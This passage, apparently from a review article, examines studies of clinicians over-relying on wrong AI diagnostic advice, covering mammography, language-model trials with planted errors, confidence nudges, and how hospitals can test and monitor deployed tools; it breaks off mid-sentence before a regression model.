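For the other large experiment from 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). Each clinician read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the clinicians judged two of the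 cases without AI, to establish their baseline accuracy.

Six others came with an AI prediction, either from a standard model or from a systematically biased one. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The image-based explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice when the model was wrong.

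According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased predictions. The 11.3-point drop is measured against unaided judgement, so comparing it with the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment doesn't show that radiologists are easier to mislead.

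If these gains and losses carried over to practice, a tool would do more harm than good on average only when its predictions were biased in more than about 28% of cases (4.4 ÷ 15.7). Below that rate, the average would show a net benefit and hide the harm in the biased cases, as Goddard warned.

Other studies also found little benefit from simple explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it, a further gain that could be due to chance.

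In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Neither experiment focused on wrong advice, so neither shows directly whether explanations help clinicians resist it. But in the dosing experiment, doctors' opinions of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to whether it had changed their prescriptions. If a hospital asks its staff whether explanations keep them alert, they may therefore answer sincerely but incorrectly.

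### Cancers that the software missed

Researchers had already studied omission errors with older image-marking software. *The message matters* cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, repeated the test with a current commercial tool and recorded where readers looked. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The tool, from Lunit, marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 and falsely marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. It correctly marked the cancer in 26 cases and correctly marked nothing in the remaining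 six.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These omission errors are good evidence of overreliance because the same readers found many of these cancers without AI.

The false marks had the opposite effect from what automation bias would predict. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did when the tool displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers probably took a low score as reassurance. If so, they treated what the researchers counted as a "false positive" more like advice that the area was probably harmless.

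The order of the readings could also explain both results. All ten readers worked without AI first, and if they had become less likely to recall women for further tests by the second reading, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data count somewhat against this. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the readers' gaze changed only when the tool was wrong, whereas a general change of habit should have affected every kind of case. Having half the readers start with the AI would have settled the question.

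Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced searching. On those cases, the readers' eyes came to rest on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. Telling readers to search the whole image would not correct that mistake.

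The MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, provides some evidence on the net effect in live screening. Researchers randomly assigned over 105,000 participants in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 participants, compared with 1.76), and sensitivity was higher (80.5%, compared with 73.8%). The extra cancers that AI helped to find therefore outweighed any omission errors it led to. The trial doesn't show how many such errors there were, and a hospital with a less accurate tool can't assume the same balance.

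### Learning from patients' outcomes

In practice, clinicians sometimes find out what happened to their patients and could learn that a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to treat imaginary patients who had an invented disease, using a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug.

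Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each label group from 0 to 100.

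| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug useless) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians rated the drug almost exactly right for "lowly sensitive" patients and too highly for "highly sensitive" patients. But the "lowly sensitive" patients fared worse, because physicians more often withheld a drug that would have helped them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of "lowly sensitive" patients would recover, so the wrong labels produced outcomes that seemed to confirm them. To detect the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

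That loop can't explain the second experiment, in which patients with either label recovered equally often whether or not they got the drug. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it higher. They may have focused on the patients who recovered after taking the drug and paid too little attention to those who recovered without it.

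All the physicians saw the labels, so the experiments can't show how well they would have judged the drug without an AI. People often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, and the physicians might have done so even without the labels. But the drug had the same effect in both groups, so the labels must have caused the gap between them.

Whether this counts as overreliance depends on how much the physicians could have known. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was unproven. Deferring was clearly sensible for the first few patients. By the end of the first experiment, an average physician had treated about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "lowly sensitive" patients and seen 70% of each group recover. With numbers that small,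 the real recovery rates could still differ by more than 25 points. A careful physician had good reason to doubt the labels but could not have disproved them. The failure is clearer in the second experiment, where physicians still thought the drug worked even though many untreated patients recovered.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI in general nor their ratings of this AI's reliability were related to how far they let the labels guide treatment. Together with the dosing experiment, this suggests that surveying trust is a poor way to find out who is overreliant.

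### How far the results apply to live care

Experimenters use high error rates because studying rare errors would require too many cases. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set, and Taib's tool was wrong in 47% of cases. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a randomised study of 22 physicians, the AI's list omitted the right diagnosis in half of the 16 cases. The number of clinicians misled in such a study therefore does not indicate how many a real tool would mislead. To estimate that, a hospital needs to know how often its tool is wrong and how much a wrong output lowers accuracy. Experiments can help estimate only the drop in accuracy.

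Even that effect may depend on how common errors are, since complacency seems to grow when a tool is usually right. If so, each error does more harm in practice than in the experiments, where errors are much more common.

The proportion of sick patients in a test set matters in a similar way. Two-thirds of the women in Taib's test set had cancer, as did half of those in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe puts the figure in a North American screening population at about 0.4% and warns that the rarity of a disease affects how people search for it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so omission errors may be more common in live screening than in these test sets.

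The main problem with simulated advice is which cases it gets wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, which suggests that convincing simulated advice can substitute for a real system's. But researchers who invent errors can put them on easy cases that clinicians would have got right alone, while a real tool's errors may fall mostly on cases that clinicians also tend to get wrong. Experiments with invented errors can therefore exaggerate the harm. Taib's study avoids this problem because its wrong advice came from a working product.

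Participants also know that no patient will be harmed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* lists this as a limitation, since it may have changed how much physicians relied on the advice. Participants might check the advice less because nothing is at stake, or more because researchers are watching. In live care, a second reader or a follow-up test may catch a mistake, but clinicians also face interruptions and a queue of other patients.

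### Running a small test before introduction

A hospital can run a small version of these experiments before it switches a tool on. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose tests with incorrect advice as one safeguard. They suggest measuring how often staff agree with wrong advice, how often they override the tool and how long they take to verify its output. They would hold the workflow's owner and clinical leaders accountable for acting on the results. They say the safeguards they propose still need testing. There is no standard procedure for a hospital to copy, but the published experiments suggest a workable one.

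The hospital would start with old cases from its own archive in which a biopsy or later follow-up has established the correct diagnosis. It would run the tool on them and select, say, 12 that the tool got wrong and 48 that it got right. The 12 should include both false alarms and missed findings. The tool's own errors are better than invented ones because they are the kind that staff will encounter in practice.

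Ten clinicians then read all 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. Half use the tool in the first round and half in the second, so practice and memory don't favour either condition. The tool's output should appear exactly as it will in live use. The clinicians should know the tool makes mistakes, but not how many they will see.

The main result is the difference in accuracy on the 12 wrong-advice cases with and without the tool. If clinicians get most of these wrong without the tool, the cases are too hard to reveal much overreliance, and the hospital should look for others. It should also compare accuracy on the other 48 cases, or it may reject a tool that helps more than it harms. The hospital can roughly estimate the two reliance ratios from the same readings, using the unaided reading in place of the clinician's first decision.

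A test of this size can detect only large effects. Ten clinicians and 12 wrong outputs give 120 readings in each condition. If clinicians make errors in 30% of readings unaided and 50% with the tool, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about plus or minus 12 points. With three clinicians, it is about 22 points, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because errors tend to cluster by clinician and by case. Twelve cases are also far too few to judge any individual clinician, and staff are more likely to take part if the hospital promises not to use the results that way.

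The hospital can make the test more realistic by adding cases that the tool gets right. If the tool is wrong in 5% of local cases, a set with 12 errors needs 240 cases to match that rate. At 30 seconds per mammogram, about the time Taib's readers took, each round would take two hours instead of half an hour. This is feasible for mammograms, but probably not for long written cases.

The hospital would estimate the harm in practice by multiplying the drop in accuracy by the tool's local error rate. For example, if the tool misses 8% of cancers, and the share of those cancers that staff catch falls by 20 percentage points when they use it, the hospital would miss an additional 1.6% of all cancers through omission errors, before offsetting the extra cancers that the tool helps to find. This assumes that staff will behave in routine work a year later as they did in the test. None of the experiments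 described here followed the same clinicians into live care to check this.

A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If clinicians in a quiet room, warned that the tool is fallible, still follow errors they could have caught, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a busy ward. The hospital can then change how the output appears, such as by hiding it until the clinician has recorded an opinion, and test again. A good result shows only that staff could catch the errors before they got used to the tool.

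The result also applies only to the version the hospital tested. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She advises each institution to evaluate its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases. These evaluations would reveal new errors in the tool, but the hospital would have to repeat the readings with cases its clinicians don't remember to find out whether staff catch those errors.

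## Experiments with wrong advice from language models

A mark on a mammogram is a single claim, but a language model's advice may include a diagnosis, reasons for it and a recommended next step. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right, and a wrong diagnosis often comes with plausible reasons. Experimenters therefore have to choose which part of the advice to make wrong and which part of the clinician's response to score.

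### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences has run two randomised trials with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and choose whether to open ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case.

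Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the most likely diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

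The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because everyone in the trial had received it.

The drop on the altered cases was probably larger than 14 points. If the scores average all six cases, and both groups of physicians did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole gap comes from the three altered ones, where it would be 23 points on the raw scores or 28 on the adjusted ones. The second assumption may not hold, because a physician who spotted one planted error might have stopped trusting the correct recommendations too. Part of the gap would then be underreliance.

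Both groups received advice, so the trial measures the effect of replacing mostly good advice with wrong advice in half the cases. That effect combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Another Pakistani trial gives a rough idea of how large the loss of help could be. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that 58 physicians scored 71.4% on six written cases with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, a difference of about 29 points. If good advice helped the physicians in Qazi's trial as much, losing it would explain the entire drop on the altered cases, and the planted errors would have left them no worse off than having no advice.

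The two trials aren't directly comparable, since their cases and scores may differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why the 14 points shouldn't be quoted as the harm done by wrong advice. The 14 points may also understate that harm. The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), ruled out only deliberate errors in the control group's advice. If ChatGPT made some mistakes of its own, the control group scored lower than it would have with perfect advice, which narrowed the gap.

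### Wrong information or a bias towards machines?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They argue that it shows the effect of wrong information, which also misleads doctors when it comes from a human consultant, rather than a bias specific to advice from machines.

The objection is right about the design. A diagnostic score doesn't show whether a physician let ChatGPT replace their own search for evidence. The physician could have read the case carefully, weighed ChatGPT's argument as they would a colleague's, and found it convincing. Some evidence also supports the objection. In the experiment mentioned earlier, physicians received the same wrong advice under an AI's name or a human expert's, and accuracy fell about equally.

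A further arm could distinguish between the two readings. Its physicians would receive the same recommendations with the same three errors, but would be told that an experienced colleague wrote them. If their scores fell as much as those of the physicians who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the errors alone would explain the drop. If their scores fell less, the ChatGPT label would explain part of it. People may follow colleagues more or less readily in general, so a careful version would also need an arm that attributes the unaltered advice to the colleague, and would compare how much the errors lowered scores under each label.

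Such a trial would have to be bigger than the first. With 22 physicians in each arm, the margin of error would be about 6 points for each drop and about 8 for the difference between the drops, so a modest machine effect would go undetected. An unaided arm would also be worth adding, to address the separate question of how much of the gap is harm.

This dispute matters less for a hospital than its participants may think. The physicians had the case notes, reference sources and about 12 minutes per case, which gave them some chance to check the advice. Following a planted error can therefore be overreliance, whatever the psychology behind it. The source of the error matters more because it affects how many clinicians are misled. A mistaken consultant misleads the colleagues who ask for advice that day, but a tool with a systematic fault can give the same wrong advice to every clinician who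 uses it.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Some newer experiments record what clinicians think before they see the advice, which the trial in Pakistan did not. The most informative is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and answered again. CORA's wrong answers were its own errors, produced by the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout.

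Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 pairs of answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues calculate a relative AI reliance of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, the two ratios explained earlier. The second figure means that physicians who began with the right answer gave it up in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

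Both ratios changed dramatically with the physicians' opinion of the sources:

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| First answer right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources, a common-sense precaution against fluent but false answers, protected these physicians well only when the sources plainly failed to support CORA. The study required them to judge every source, yet when a source seemed to fit, they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Physicians on a busy ward may not get even this limited protection, because nobody requires them to open the links.

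However, being persuaded by CORA's answer may have influenced how the physicians judged its sources. A physician who already doubts their own answer may read a vague passage as support for CORA's. The researchers told participants to judge the sources separately from the answer, but did not randomize the sources. A stricter test would attach a relevant-looking source to a wrong answer for half the physicians and an irrelevant one for the other half. The counts in the table's bottom row are also small.

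CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. They rejected 61 right answers that would have corrected their own mistakes, and replaced 17 of their own right answers with CORA's wrong ones. The other six of the 23 harmful changes happened when CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so they look like ordinary second thoughts.

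A stronger model would make fewer errors but would still make some. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5, it correctly answered 93.0% of a large set of multiple-choice questions and 80.5% of open-ended questions from case reports published after GPT-5's training ended.

Real model errors also made some diagnoses worse in an experiment on rare blood diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each from real admission records, first alone, then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved, while specialists did not clearly benefit. When the ten suggestions left out the right disease, performance often failed to improve or got worse, though only the declines count as harm.

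Clinicians may be poor judges of whether AI advice has helped or harmed their decisions. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. This is another reason not to depend on staff surveys to detect overreliance.

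### A traffic light on the advice

The second trial from Lahore tested a way to reduce overreliance. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, this time for all participants. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numeric rating with a red, orange or green light for each case. The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

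Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings set the colour of the light. The trial's registration, reproduced under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. ChatGPT-5.1 was therefore rating its own recommendations, with the other two models as a counterbalance. The light was red when the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100%, and green only when all three models were completely confident.

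A physician could earn the extra points in two ways. A red light might prompt them to go back to the case, look for evidence against ChatGPT's diagnosis and find the mistake. Or they might learn to reject every diagnosis marked red and accept the rest. In the second case, the physician relies on the light instead of ChatGPT and is no better at spotting errors than before.

Shifting reliance from a physician's own checks to a warning light can reduce errors if the light flags more wrong recommendations than the physician would catch. Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong recommendations, and a physician checking unaided catches 50 of them. If the physician stops checking and relies on a light that turns red for 80, then 20 errors reach patients instead of 50. If the light turns red for only 30, 70 errors reach patients.

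Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well the light detects mistakes. ChatGPT has a good chance of disagreeing with a recommendation that a researcher has altered, because it would not have written the altered version itself. In everyday use, ChatGPT would be rating its own mistake, and the other two models may have learned the same mistake from similar texts. The lights would then be green or orange when a warning is most needed. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive, Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, warned that clinicians who use AI to check AI will end up comparing hallucinations instead of catching them.

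Cases in which the light is wrong would show whether physicians judge the advice better or have only shifted their reliance from the advice to the light. If physicians with the light accept wrong advice marked green more often than physicians who see no light, they have relied on the light. If they also reject good advice more often when it's marked red, the gain in safety comes with underreliance. The registration lists a comparison across the colours as a secondary aim, but the 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong advice. The trial also tested both cues together, so the light may not account for the whole gain.

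The two trials scored cases differently, so comparing the 7.6 points with the 14.0 in the first trial doesn't show that the cues undo half the harm. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the top diagnosis could earn up to 18 points per case in the second trial, while most other items earned one point or less. In the plan for the first trial, the top diagnosis could earn two points. The second trial's score therefore depends much more on getting the diagnosis right.

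### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In a consultation, the doctor has to ask for facts that a written case would present all at once. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied an assistant that follows the conversation and continually updates a list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, which runs on GPT-4o. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients chosen for being difficult to diagnose. The researchers randomly switched the assistant's display on for 140 consultations and off for 120.

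Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they were more likely to include the right one when the assistant's display was on (74.6% against 62.3% with it off, after adjustment). The assistant kept running in the background when the display was off, which makes it possible to measure how often doctors reach its diagnosis on their own. The counts for right suggestions below are calculated from the paper's totals.

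| Doctor's first diagnosis matched | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| A right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When wrong suggestions were shown, doctors' answers matched them 57% of the time, but this overstates how often doctors followed them. At the match rate seen when suggestions were hidden, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, so showing the suggestions could have caused only about eight. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the apparent overreliance could be due to chance.

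Showing doctors the suggestion increased their agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. One would expect this if doctors were swayed by the assistant but could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, although the numbers are too small to establish this.

The doctor can also influence the assistant. A doctor who suspects acid reflux asks about heartburn, the patient mentions it, and the assistant counts the answer as evidence for reflux. The assistant's suggestion may then match a wrong diagnosis that the doctor already had in mind. When the display is on, the assistant's prompts also change the doctor's questions, so the consultations that end in a wrong suggestion may differ between the two conditions in ways that randomisation can't correct.

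A hospital can use the background method by recording, during a silent trial, how often clinicians independently make the same mistakes as the tool. After the tool goes live, the hospital can check whether clinicians match its wrong outputs more often than they did in the trial. The 13 doctors rated the assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.5 for satisfaction, so staff may not report problems unprompted.

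### The right category and the wrong treatment

All these experiments concentrate on diagnosis, but wrong advice can also change a patient's care without changing the diagnosis. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, scored diagnosis and management separately. Twenty radiology residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, without images, that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an estimated risk of cancer, which the researchers had made wrong in half of the 300 readings. Residents assigned a BI-RADS category and chose between biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and routine annual screening.

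| | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, right category | 57% | 39% |
| Early-stage residents, right management | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents, right category | 88% | 85% |
| Advanced residents, right management | 91% | 89% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. Among early-stage residents, wrong estimates reduced accuracy more for management than for the category. On reports that described a cancer, these residents chose the right management in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was right and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong.

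Residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate in 93 readings. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that in 18 of these (19.4%), the resident still changed the management to fit the estimate. For example, a resident might correctly grade a lump as suspicious but, after seeing a low estimated risk, recommend a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy.

"Changed" is an inference, because no resident chose a management plan before seeing the estimate. Some of the 18 may have made the same choice without it. The paper contrasts the 19.4% with the opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right management, which it reports in 4.3% of evaluations. That figure cannot be correct given the paper's own totals. Residents chose the right management in 101 of the 150 readings with a wrong estimate. At most 75 of those 101 can also have had the right category, so at least 26 readings (17% of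 the 150) combined a wrong category with the right management.

Residents' category and management choices were also sometimes mismatched when the AI was right. For the reports of cancer with a correct estimate, early-stage residents chose the right management 23 times but the right category only 11 times. Inexperience with the grading system could explain many such mismatches, so the 19.4% is weak evidence that residents judge the category independently and then defer to the AI on management.

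The simpler comparison, across all residents, is more reliable. Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct categories by 10.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They reduced the share of correct management decisions by 16.7 points, which is probably not due to chance. Monitoring only the category might have shown no convincing effect, even though more patients would have received the wrong follow-up.

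To catch this, a hospital needs to record the tool's diagnosis separately from its recommended action, and the clinician's diagnosis separately from the action they took. The clinician's action is often easier to find than their diagnosis, since prescriptions, referrals and biopsy orders are recorded. But the action is harder to judge, because a biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer but not whether an early follow-up scan was a reasonable choice at the time. Where more than one plan is defensible, an expert panel should list the acceptable ones before it learns what the tool recommended or the clinician did.

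## What logs of deployed tools can show

Experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. A hospital can start to find out whether this happens in routine care by examining the logs that most clinical software already keeps. Logs cover every case, including those overnight, and cost little to collect. But they record only what happened on screen, not whether the tool's output was wrong or whether the clinician could have known.

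*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals link records of what the tool displayed, what the clinician then did, and what happened to the patient in each case. The proposal is conceptual and includes no patient data. Kirchhoff and colleagues note that early effects, such as a changed test order, are easier to attribute to a tool than later ones, such as a death or a readmission.

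Some logs lack most of this chain. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight months of logs from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Kenya whose staff could ask a language model for advice. For each visit, the logs recorded whether the clinician had used the model, how often, with which ready-made prompt, and whether they had given the answer a thumbs up or down. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. The logs contained neither the advice nor the clinician's decision, so they show adoption but not whether clinicians followed the model's advice, right or wrong.

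### What each signal can mean

Even a complete log leaves room for several explanations of the same signal:

| What the software records | Possible sign of overreliance | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Output displayed | A wrong output was on screen before a wrong decision | The clinician never read it, or had already decided |
| Time to decision | Acceptance within seconds | An easy case or a fast, experienced reader |
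| Acceptance | A rising rate | A better tool, easier cases, justified trust, pressure from managers |
| Override and reason | A falling rate | Fewer false alerts, or clinicians tired of giving reasons |
| Edits | Wrong text left unchanged | The clinician had independently reached the same wrong view |
| Later outcome | Harm after accepted advice | The illness would have taken the same course anyway |

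Suppose agreement with a chest X-ray tool rises from 80% to 88% over a year. If radiologists are deferring more, they will accept more of its wrong outputs. If the developer has improved the tool, it will produce fewer wrong outputs, though radiologists may accept the same share of them as before. If the hospital has started sending more healthy patients for X-rays, agreement will rise because normal scans are easier for both the tool and the radiologists. If radiologists have learned which findings the tool gets right, they will accept more of those while still rejecting its typical mistakes. To choose between these explanations, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong.

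There is some evidence that users' trust is justified. In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described learning where a tool tends to err, rechecking those areas and moving faster elsewhere. One said that users become "more accepting" over time. But a radiologist who had started deferring to the tool too readily might describe the change the same way.

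*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* covers a tool in live use for finding blood clots in the lungs, and its results are just as ambiguous. In two surveys six months apart, the share of radiologists who said the tool made them feel more secure rose from 46% to 78%. The published percentages fit 24 respondents in the first survey and only 9 or 18 in the second, so a change in who answered may explain part of the increase.

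High agreement among particular staff is also a poor warning sign of overreliance. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a reader study from Singapore, consultants agreed with the AI in 84% of readings, and senior and junior residents in about 81%. The consultants also matched the AI most closely before they had seen its output, probably because both were more often right. In the ear-disease study described earlier, Yi and colleagues counted only cases in which the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the software's. Professors deferred to the software in 66% of these cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. A log that records only final agreement could therefore make senior clinicians appear to defer more than their colleagues when they actually defer less.

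Drug alerts are much older than language models, and overrides have been the usual signal of how clinicians respond to them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians in an emergency department overrode about two-thirds of alerts. Residents did so most often, followed by fellows and senior faculty, so inexperience does not always lead to deference. Residents may have been worse at judging the alerts, or they may have been entering orders that a senior colleague had already decided on. Physicians also overrode fewer alerts for the most severely ill patients (57.1%) than for the least ill (63.5%), so a change in the mix of patients can change the override rate.

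An override may not be a decision, because when an alert doesn't interrupt, a physician may "override" it without having noticed it. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tracked overrides after a hospital's 2016 launch of an alert system that avoids pop-up windows.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert are not reliable evidence of careful judgement either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers initially judged 338 of 496 overrides appropriate. When they checked the patients' charts, they found that in 124 of the 338 (37%), the prescriber had not carried out the intended action. Among staff physicians, the figure was 53%.

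When hospitals do check whether outputs were right, they may use a standard that the tool has influenced. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Most of their AI projects were not yet fully live. The most common way of monitoring a tool was to compare its results with the radiologist's report afterwards. If the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, this comparison hides overreliance. When the tool misses a tumour and the radiologist follows it, the two agree and the hospital counts the case as a success for both, so the tool appears more accurate the more radiologists defer to it.

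### FAMOS: tracking agreement at two NHS sites

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is an attempt to detect growing deference from agreement alone. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested it at two of the trusts that run hospitals in the UK's National Health Service. "Federated" means patient data stay at each hospital and only summary results leave. FAMOS runs on a platform made by Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of the paper's authors.

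The study simulated live monitoring with old chest X-rays. Each site had four readers, two for each of two commercial AI products. Each reader saw 180 images with the AI's findings, 18 in each of ten sessions over three months, and pressed "Accept" or "Reject" for each image. To accept an output, the reader had to agree with every finding the AI reported. A reader who rejected it chose a reason, such as "results incorrect", from a short list.

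Luis and colleagues analysed the answers with mixed-effects logistic regression. If *p* is the probability that a reader accepts an output, the model is:

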